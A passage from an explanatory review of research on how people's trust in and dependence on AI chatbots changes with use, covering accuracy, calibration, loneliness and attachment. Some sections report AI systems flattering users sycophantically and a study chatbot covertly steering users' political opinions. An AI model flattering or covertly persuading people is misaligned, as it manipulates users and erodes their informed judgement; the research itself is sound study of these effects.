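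Knowing how the technology works may raise or lower trust. Some of the San Diego students said the lecture's explanation had raised their trust. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 university students, the more students felt they understood language models, the less they trusted ChatGPT. Frequent users trusted it more, but the survey didn't follow anyone over time, so they may have used it often because they already trusted it.

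In *Learner perception changes of ChatGPT over ten days*, Han, Lee and Ham (2026) surveyed 23 people before and after a programming course that used ChatGPT. Their trust in it rose, and so did their tendency to see it as having human psychological qualities. This fits the idea that human-likeness builds trust, but ChatGPT had also helped beginners write programs, which gave them a good reason to trust it regardless of its personality. Their concerns about privacy rose along with their trust.

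### Trust moved both ways among Snapchat users

Much of what people ask a social chatbot can't be tested the way code can, by seeing whether it works. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 young Swedes and Norwegians to use My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks in 2024. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and the participants had little experience with My AI. They answered open-ended questions after one week, halfway through and at the end. The study describes how their trust changed, but it used no rating scale to measure by how much.

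Most participants found Snapchat's My AI useful for everyday suggestions, but many would not rely on it for scientific or factual information because it gave no sources. Some found it more natural to talk to over the month and discovered new uses for it, though nobody reported a strong bond with it. Others grew more critical as they noticed errors, advertising and how little they knew about what Snapchat did with their data.

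Several people said they greeted My AI or spoke politely to it almost by instinct, even though they knew it was a machine. Landerberg and colleagues quote one such comment from the first survey, but they don't report whether the politeness lasted the whole month.

Too much friendliness lowered some participants' trust. One said the chatbot felt "like a system to stroke one's ego rather than something constructive". Flattery may have made its other answers less believable, since users can't tell whether an idea is good from a chatbot that praises everything. Snapchat's commercial motives probably added to the suspicion. One woman who thought My AI was pretending to be her friend also complained that it kept sending her adverts.

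People who used My AI like a search engine were often disappointed, while those who thought of it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of vague answers. A human-like manner could therefore help people keep trusting a chatbot that makes mistakes, by leading them to judge it as company rather than as a source of information. But the participants chose how to think of My AI, so those who wanted company may have cared less about accuracy from the start.

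### More empathy without more trust

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether friendly conversation by itself makes people trust AI. For five evenings, 52 university students in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for about five minutes each evening. For another five, they wrote a journal instead. The researchers randomized the order for each student, left two days between the two activities and gave the same questionnaire after each.

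They reported the differences as *d*, which here means:

*d* = average difference between a person's two scores ÷ standard deviation of those differences

| Rating | After ChatGPT | After journaling | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | 0.74 |
| How alive AI seems (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| How human-like AI seems (1–5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.08 |
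| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.01 |

Students rated AI as much more empathic after talking to ChatGPT than after journaling, but they did not trust it more or think it more intelligent. The difference in how human-like they rated it was not statistically significant.

This supports the distinction between affective and cognitive trust. The trust questionnaire covered topics such as AI's reliability and correctness. Five chats about a student's day give almost no information about these, so a student who bases her trust on evidence has no reason to change it. But the chats give her an impression of how sympathetically ChatGPT responds. If trust were just a general feeling of goodwill, both ratings should have risen.

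The support is only partial, because perceived empathy isn't the same as affective trust. A student can think ChatGPT responds with understanding and still not feel close enough to confide in it. Also, the students rated AI in general rather than ChatGPT specifically, so some may have changed their minds about ChatGPT without changing their ratings.

A small effect on trust is also possible, since the plausible range for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.21 points. Of the students, 27 talked to ChatGPT in the first week and journaled in the second. If the conversations had raised their trust and the effect had lasted, it would have raised both of each student's scores, hiding part of the difference.

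The researchers took no measurements before the experiment, so the results compare two activities and don't show growth over time. The conversations lasted only about 25 minutes in total, so the study also can't show whether people who feel understood for months start to believe the AI's factual claims.

Trust may develop differently when people use a chatbot for emotional support over a longer period. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, used diaries, chat transcripts and interviews to study 24 people who often turned to assistants such as ChatGPT for support. Their trust came partly from familiarity, which grew as the AI's replies became more personal, and also from understanding how the AI worked and knowing they controlled the conversation. The AI's personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage some of this trust and make it easier to forget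 that they were talking to a machine. The study included only frequent users, so it leaves out anyone who tried an AI for support and didn't trust it.

### Willingness to hand over tasks

Trust matters in practice when people hand a task or decision to an AI. The six-survey panel of American adults, whose users moved towards seeing AI as a tool, also measured willingness to do this. Ehrhardt planned to test whether people trust an AI more as it comes to seem more useful or less creepy, and whether that trust makes them more willing to let AI make decisions. The last survey also asked how many tasks people had completed with AI, to test whether that earlier willingness led to actual use.

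To do this, he compares each person with their own average:

within-person score = rating in one survey − the person's average rating across surveys

Suppose a woman usually gives her assistant a creepiness rating of 3, but in March she gives it a 5, about 2 points above her average, after it mentions something she doesn't remember telling it. If her trust is below her own average in May, and many others show the same sequence, creepiness probably comes before the loss of trust. Comparing suspicious people with trusting people couldn't show that order. This method still can't rule out another cause, such as a news story in February that made the assistant seem both creepy and untrustworthy.

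Ehrhardt also planned to test whether bad changes affect trust more than good ones. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's database shows that the panel measured trust in an AI's competence separately from trust in its dependability, which makes the panel well suited to these questions.

His conference abstract describes these tests but gives no results. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026) reports some general findings from his doctoral thesis. Whether people followed an AI's suggestions depended partly on how useful or creepy it seemed. People who trusted an AI delegated to it only if they were also willing to transfer responsibility to a machine. In some situations, people preferred AI to human experts even though they considered the experts more trustworthy. The thesis combined several studies and the institute gives no figures, so it is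 unclear which findings came from the panel.

WRKdefined's podcast summary *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* probably describes the same panel, with six surveys of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months. People became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and share information with it, especially for personally meaningful activities, but their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. Those who trusted AI more or saw it as more human-like were more willing to delegate and share.

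The summary interprets the decline as people calibrating their trust rather than getting used to AI. But people may have other reasons to keep a personal task for themselves. The panel's first survey asked about condolence cards, and someone might think ChatGPT would write an excellent one but still feel they should write to a grieving friend themselves. Without knowing how well the AI did each task, we can't tell whether people's willingness to use it moved closer to its actual reliability.

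People also distinguish between taking advice and giving up a decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring as long as it didn't make the final choice. Someone can therefore come to trust an AI's answers more without becoming more willing to let it decide.

### Accuracy or a human-like manner?

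| Study | Length | People | What it measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students | 8 months | 222 | Trust in ChatGPT | Fell |
| Shah and colleagues | Lecture, then 10 days | 71 | Trust in Copilot | Rose on average; more people reported falls after the project |
| Han and colleagues | 10 days | 23 | Trust in ChatGPT | Rose |
| Landerberg and colleagues | 4 weeks | 27 | Accounts of trust in My AI | Rose for some, fell for others |
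| Ho and colleagues | 5 days of chat | 52 | Trust in AI | No clear difference from journaling |
| WRKdefined's summary | 10 months | Over 1,000 | Willingness to delegate | Fell, mostly for personal tasks |

The apparent rise in trust over a few days and fall over several months in the table may have little to do with time, because none of these studies measured the same people's trust after ten days and again after eight months. Both ten-day studies took place on courses that taught people to use the AI, and the eight-month study was about ChatGPT as it was in 2023. The ten-month result is about handing over tasks rather than believing answers.

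People's experience of an AI's accuracy explains the changes in trust better than its human-likeness does. The San Diego students mostly cited correct or incorrect code as their reason, and many Snapchat users judged My AI by whether they could verify what it told them. In Singapore, friendly conversation that didn't test accuracy made no clear difference to trust. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, too, competence affected trust much more than warmth did.

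But people can only report the influences they notice. A programmer will remember a bug that took him an evening to fix, but may not realise that Copilot's confident tone made him check less. The panel summary also links human-likeness to delegation, but that link comes from comparing different people, and Klein and Utz found no support for a similar influence within the same person over time.

A simple model shows how both influences could operate at different times. Suppose a user starts with an impression of a chatbot, as if she had already seen ten of its answers, and then updates it as she sees more:

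expected accuracy = (right answers in her first impression + answers that seem right) ÷ (10 + answers seen)

In this invented example, a user starts out as if she had already seen ten answers from the chatbot, nine of them right if it is warm and seven if it is plain. She therefore expects the warm chatbot to be right 90% of the time and the plain one 70%. Whichever chatbot she uses, she then sees 40 answers, of which 32 are right, and notices every mistake. Her estimate becomes (9 + 32) ÷ 50, or 82%, for the warm chatbot and (7 + 32) ÷ 50, or 78%, for the plain one. The advantage of warmth shrinks from 20 points to 4 because her estimate now depends mostly on answers she has seen.

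The warm chatbot's manner might also make her less careful, so that she misses four of its eight mistakes. Her estimate for it would then stay at (9 + 36) ÷ 50, or 90%, while her estimate for the plain one would still be 78%. The warm chatbot would keep most of its advantage, even though she would honestly say that she trusts it because it is nearly always right.

Human-likeness should therefore affect trust less over time for code that fails visibly, but it may keep its influence for marriage advice, since users might never find out that the advice was bad. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people a warm or plain assistant for several months, giving them tasks with and without checkable answers, and recording their trust and the mistakes they notice.

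## Does experience teach people when to rely on an assistant?

The Dutch students who came to trust ChatGPT less may have become better or worse at using it. The drop was an improvement if they had trusted it too much at first, but it left them too suspicious if they had trusted it about the right amount. Their ratings can't show which happened, because the study didn't compare the ratings with how often ChatGPT was right. The same is true for the student programmers whose trust in Copilot rose.

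*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and other machines that act on their behalf. People misuse automation when they rely on it for more than it can do, and disuse it when they reject help it could give. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a faulty navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

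Lee and See discuss both calibration, the match between trust and what a system can do, and "resolution", how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of recipes and 65% of bus times. A woman asks about each equally often and expects it to be right 80% of the time on both. Her trust matches the assistant's average accuracy, but she will miss buses by trusting it too much on bus times and will double-check recipes more often than she needs to.

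People who trust automation more aren't necessarily worse at catching its mistakes. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high for complacency, a general tendency to trust automation, detected 53% of a system's failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's abilities, but say that this needs more research.

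### A hundred answers about voting

In October 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from a test of seven AI products on questions that voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of sampled answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

Suppose someone asks 100 such questions and gets 14 wrong answers. She can check any answer on the election office's website, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the mistake. The table shows her results under four ways of checking.

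| What she does | Answers checked | Errors left | Right answers accepted unchecked | Wrong answers accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Checks a random half | 50 | About 7 | 50% | 50% |
| Checks a well-chosen half that contains 12 errors | 50 | 2 | 56% | 14% |
| Checks a well-chosen fifth that contains 9 errors | 20 | 5 | 87% | 36% |

She accepts 50 answers without checking them whether she checks a random half or a well-chosen half, so she might report the same level of trust in a survey. But choosing well leaves two errors instead of seven. The gap between the last two columns measures how well she tells good answers from bad. It is zero if she accepts everything or checks at random, and 42 points if she chooses well.

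Her trust could even rise as her judgement improves. If she checks a random half of 100 answers at first and later checks only the well-chosen fifth, the number she accepts unchecked rises from 50 to 80, but the number of errors she misses falls from seven to five.

Some errors also matter more than others. Only 5.9% of the sampled answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If both errors she misses are of this kind, she may lose her vote despite choosing well.

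About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Someone who had correctly learned to expect nine right answers in ten from ChatGPT would be badly overconfident if she expected the same from Claude. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. These rates cover only questions about voting, so they don't show how accurate these products are on recipes or code.

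### When mistakes can teach

People can learn from an assistant's mistakes only if they find out about them. They learn most when an error is visible, they discover it quickly, and they can trace it to the assistant.

Code often meets all three conditions. If a program crashes seconds after someone adds code from an assistant, they know something is wrong and have a good idea what caused it. But some faulty code runs without an error message. A program that calculates sales tax at last year's rate won't crash, and its user may not notice the mistake until an accountant finds it.

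Personal advice may meet none of the conditions. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to lend his brother money, and it advises him to refuse. Over the next two years the brothers drift apart. He can't know whether a loan would have kept them close, and his brother's move to another city might explain the drift just as well. If the assistant told him what he wanted to hear, he has even less reason to doubt the advice.

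If an assistant gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, she can see the mistake and trace it to the assistant, but she finds out too late, when a poll worker turns her away. She may have to wait two years for the next chance to use what she learned.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed people about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements language models sometimes produce. Most participants lived in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Among those who had, 58% named poor quality as the main sign of a hallucination, so they may have missed mistakes in well-written answers.

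Some participants lost trust in AI during the survey, after the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". They had apparently not learned this caution from using AI themselves.

Checking can reveal errors that users would otherwise miss. A student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. In the study's survey, students trusted ChatGPT more for coding and summarising than for producing citations. But their trust in its summaries may be less well founded than their trust in its code, because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, and then they have little chance of noticing what it left out.

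People also misjudge an assistant's accuracy because they choose which answers to check. The woman who checks the well-chosen half finds errors in 24% of those answers, but only 4% of the answers she accepts without checking are wrong. Someone who checks nothing may find no errors and conclude that there are none.

Random spot checks avoid this problem, but a few checks reveal little. If 14% of answers are wrong, the chance that ten random checks find no errors is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 82%. As assistants become more accurate, users make fewer serious mistakes but also have fewer chances to learn when to be careful.

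Familiarity may lead people to stop checking. In a study Lee and See describe, workers adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on an understanding of how the technology worked, and finally on faith. Workers at the last stage may no longer collect the evidence that would show them they are wrong.

### When the assistant changes

Even someone who has learned exactly when to trust an assistant may have to start again after an update. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows changes in a system's capability over time. Users have difficulty adjusting their trust this way with a chatbot, because the company can replace the model while the name, voice and screen stay the same.

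Suppose a man has seen 200 answers from an assistant, 80% of them right. An update raises its accuracy to 95%, and he then sees 40 more answers. If he weights all 240 answers equally, he will expect the assistant to be right 82.5% of the time and will check far more than he needs to. If accuracy had instead fallen from 95% to 80%, he would expect 92.5% and check too little. He would do better to give recent answers more weight, but he can't know how much more unless he knows when the model changed.

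An update can also change which answers are wrong without changing how many are. If the 14 wrong answers about voting became evenly spread, the woman would catch about seven of them by checking the half she thinks riskiest, instead of 12. Her rules for spotting risky answers would be no better than chance, and she might keep following them because they used to work.

The voting test recorded one such change. Over the whole study, the AI products cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often. A voter who had learned to distrust answers based on Instagram posts would have found that lesson much less useful by the end of the month. Microsoft also told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the test's error rates may now be out of date.

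A human-like manner could help people notice a change in the model or hide it from them. Some Replika users noticed a new model because their companion became less warm. If a company changes the model but keeps the personality the same, users may assume they are still dealing with the system they know.

### Do people forgive a human-like adviser?

People who do notice errors may forgive them more readily in a machine that resembles a person. In *Almost human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Across three experiments, trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were more uncertain. When the advisers tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

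De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience". It is good when an adviser has made one unlucky mistake, but the advice in these experiments was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were adjusting too slowly.

Lee and See's review suggests why this might happen. They distinguish trust based on a system's performance from trust based on its purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether it seems intended to serve the user's interests. In research on human relationships, trust based on a person's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliability. A friendly manner may create an impression of good motives, which a few wrong answers do little to contradict. However, an AI's manner is poor evidence of why a company built it.

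The effect may not be reliable. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tested the idea again with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Participants guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently across advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that any adviser was protected from the decline. With so few participants, the study may have missed a modest effect.

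*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* tested only the effect of a chatbot's manner. In seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi, which was really a researcher following a script. Tobi addressed half of them as "friend" and the other half as "master". Everyone lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

In the first round, students invested an average of 76 coins with the friendly Tobi and 66 with the servant-like one. They had not yet seen how good its advice was, so its manner was influencing them. After the first loss, trust ratings on a ten-point scale fell by 1.5 points for the friendly Tobi and 2.6 for the servant-like one. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut their investments.

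Trust ratings and investments did not recover significantly faster with the friendly Tobi, and final ratings of its honesty, helpfulness and ability were about the same. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that friendliness also helped to repair trust, though it does seem to have softened disappointment.

After the first loss, the students' average trust rating across both groups also dropped from 8.2 to 6.2, while their average investment fell only from 76 coins to 71. Investing almost as much as before wasn't necessarily a mistake, since Tobi's advice had still paid off in three rounds out of four. The researchers had fixed the losses in advance, so the students couldn't learn which advice to reject.

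### Less trust but similar reliance

A tool that points out mistakes might change what people do as well as how they feel. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about research on Mars missions. They could question the model as they worked, with ordinary links to sources for one draft and PaperTrail for the other. PaperTrail breaks the model's answers into separate claims, matches them to evidence, and marks unsupported claims and points the answer left out.

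Participants trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2). To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft they had left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 other words and someone replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that was not statistically significant.

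Participants may have become suspicious but lacked the time or energy to act on their suspicions. The researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft, and participants found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary links. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in how much participants edited.

The measure doesn't show whether people relied on the model wisely. A participant who corrected the size of a Mars crew by changing one number would score 0.995, almost full reliance, despite fixing the most important mistake. Another could rewrite half the draft to improve its style and leave the wrong number in. To measure calibration, the researchers would have to count how many of the draft's errors remained in the final version.

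Two short tasks can't show how checking develops with practice, either. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* reports that few empirical studies have examined trust learned through use. Most research on trust in chatbots measures it only once. Longer recent studies, such as those of Copilot and of warmer and colder AIs, did not record which wrong answers people accepted.

Researchers could fill this gap by planting harmless mistakes in an assistant's answers and recording each week the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers each person accepts. If experience teaches people when to rely on the assistant, the difference between the two shares should grow. If people merely become more trusting or more suspicious, the shares should rise or fall together.

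### Eight weeks of covert argument

A familiar assistant might also influence people's opinions, and there may be no correct answer to check those against. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. Participants first spent four weeks getting familiar with the chatbot, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks.

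In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (plausible range −2 to 4). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a broader measure of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

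Many people in the covert group hardly encountered the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Adjusting for people who never saw the argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

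The influence did not clearly build up over time. Weekly surveys found no significant effect in any of the first seven weeks and no rising trend. People whose earlier conversations offered more natural openings for the argument later heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effect looked larger among people who had encountered an opening within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had encountered one within a week (0.059). This could mean that the influence faded quickly, though people's own behaviour determined which group they were in.

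People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), which is consistent with trust making people easier to influence. But the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the unmodified chatbot to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less keen to continue using it after the study. Yet they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. As with PaperTrail, suspicion did not measurably change what people did during the study.

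The experiment can't show whether a familiar chatbot is more persuasive than an unfamiliar one, because everyone spent the same four weeks getting used to it. The open conversation also took place inside a survey, with a separate chatbot, so the 21 points don't measure the effect of an established relationship. To test that, researchers could have the same chatbot make the same open argument to people who had used it for three months and to people using it for the first time.

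Velez and colleagues also studied an unsolicited argument on a subject that rarely came up, which limited covert persuasion by giving the assistant few openings. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax deduction or a rash receives its advice every time, so this limit would not protect them from a confident wrong answer.

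## When does regular use become dependence?

People can rely heavily on an assistant without being dependent on it. A programmer who opens one forty times a day is a frequent user, but he might switch to a rival tomorrow without regret. A blind woman who has an assistant read out the labels on her medicine relies on it for a practical task. A widower who says goodnight to a companion app and would grieve if it closed is attached to it, even if he talks to it for only ten minutes a day. A student who keeps chatting until four in the morning, has twice tried and failed to stop, and is failing her course is dependent.

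The blind woman would struggle without her assistant, as she would without her cane, so struggling without an AI isn't enough to show a problem. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and argue that use is problematic only if it impairs a person's life, causes distress or gets out of their control. They compare much of the remaining use to relying on a calculator. The dependency profile in the British trial is far from meeting their criteria for problematic use.

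### How questionnaires measure dependence

Many questionnaires on AI dependence use questions from research on other addictions. These cover preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and tolerance (needing more of something to get the same effect). Dagnino and colleagues found scales adapted from ones for social media, smartphones and fast food.

A newer questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates practical dependence from dependence on AI for company. People rate six statements about each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) gave it to 386 people in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The table shows some of the average ratings.

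| Statement | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel much more rewarded and pleased when completing tasks using it" | Practical | 3.1 |
| "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | Practical | 2.9 |
| "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | Practical | 2.1 |
| "I share details about my private life with it" | Relationship | 2.9 |
| "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others" | Relationship | 1.7 |

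The first two statements could describe any good tool. Suppose an accountant strongly agrees (6) with them and with the statement that he turns to AI for decisions he could make himself with some effort. He strongly disagrees (1) that he feels uneasy or less confident without it, or that he loses track of time. His practical score is 3 × 6 + 3 × 1, or 21. A second accountant slightly agrees (4) with the statements about unease, confidence and lost time, and slightly disagrees (3) with the others. Her score is 3 × 4 + 3 × 3, also 21, but only her answers suggest she may find it hard to manage without the AI.

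The questionnaire's developers don't treat a high score as a diagnosis. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) explains that it measures reliance and emotional attachment, and leaves out the relapses and complete loss of control that clinicians look for in an addiction. Other scales mix reliance with symptoms of addiction. One that Dagnino and colleagues examined includes questions about whether people find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT and whether they always prefer it for finding information. Someone who is simply satisfied with ChatGPT would be scored as partly dependent on the basis of the second question.

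Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, doubt that "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful idea. They found no convincing evidence that heavy users suffer the harm and loss of control that "addiction" implies, and they warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment. Other researchers, whose work is described in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), do use the word and blame AI addiction partly on how instantly and effortlessly chatbots grant almost any request.

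Researchers could settle more of this disagreement by surveying the same people repeatedly and asking about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and neglected work. Most of the 37 studies surveyed people only once, and more than half recruited students. A student who uses ChatGPT constantly during exams might score as dependent in May and hardly open it in July.

Taking the AI away is a more direct test of dependence, but the results also need careful interpretation. Dagnino and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding when they could no longer use it. This may be because they had lost skills or just because they no longer had a helpful tool. Only a comparison with students who had practised without AI could distinguish between these explanations.

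### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

Dependence can also harm people by replacing human company. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months to study whether chatbots make people lonelier. Participants reported how often they used chatbots socially, such as for conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

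*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. The average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year, although some people may have increased their use while others reduced it.

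In one survey, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose chatbot use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that both effects were small and about the same size. He cautioned against calling the result a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could have caused both.

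Researchers call these lagged associations, because they link one thing to another at a later time. A simple version of the analysis is:

isolation in July = a × isolation in March + b × chatbot use in March + other influences

A positive b means that if two people were equally isolated in March, the one who used chatbots more then was likely to be more isolated in July. This is better evidence than a single survey, because isolation in July can't have caused chatbot use in March. Swapping isolation and chatbot use in the equation tests whether isolation predicts later chatbot use.

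But neither result proves that one thing caused the other. A friend's serious illness, for example, could lead someone to chat more in March and feel more isolated by July. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, which helps rule out some such causes, but no survey can cover them all.

The link from chatbot use to loneliness also depended on the measure. It appeared when the researchers measured isolation with a single question, but when they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a later decline. Feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is more stable, so chatbots are less likely to change it within months.

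Measurement error could also explain the difference. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so two people who give the same answer in March may not be equally isolated. If the more isolated one uses chatbots more, her use will predict greater isolation in July even if it has no effect on her. A broader measure should reduce this error.

In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by AI in the second of three surveys were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

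The month-long French trial provides the stronger evidence that chatbots can make people lonelier, because its researchers chose at random who would have personal conversations with AI. Folk and Dunn's study followed ordinary use for longer. Together, the studies make a small harmful effect plausible, but many participants in either may have felt no effect, and neither shows that those who became lonelier were dependent.

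### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

An AI might also change how people feel about their friends without reducing the time they spend together. Ibrahim and colleagues ran experiments to test whether sycophantic, or flattering, AI does this.

In the first of the five studies, people said they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from those close to them than from AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic AI got more of both than people who used a neutral one. In the third, those who used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

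In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it, choosing from topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group). Their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions was slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.

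But they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt just as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think people were less satisfied because the AI had come so close to matching their friends. An extra study of 1,099 people did not support another possible explanation, that an AI that takes people's side in every quarrel lowers their opinion of the other person. A single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

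People's preferences about where to get advice changed early, and the change lasted all three weeks, so it may not keep growing. The difference in satisfaction was also small, and the comparison was with a neutral AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happier with no AI. None of this amounts to dependence, but someone who finds friends less satisfying may have less reason to call them the next time something goes wrong.

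People felt better understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. In the British trial, people felt less understood over time, especially by the warmest AIs. This difference may be because the British measure covered more than understanding, or because people tire of emotional language faster than of hearing that they are right.

The fifth study tested which AI people would choose, using 500 people who had not been in the three-week study. Each talked briefly with all three AIs, which were unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

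The researchers conclude that letting users choose an AI's style is unlikely to protect them from flattery. But the participants chose after three exchanges with each AI. To find out whether experience changes what people choose, researchers would have to offer the choice again after three weeks of use.

### What happens when people lose an AI

People often don't know how attached they are to something until they lose it, so a company creates a natural test of attachment when it changes or withdraws an AI that people use every day. After Replika changed in February 2023, some users missed their companion's old manner even though the company offered them a more capable model.

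Something similar happened with ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model again, and it did so in February. Users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless".

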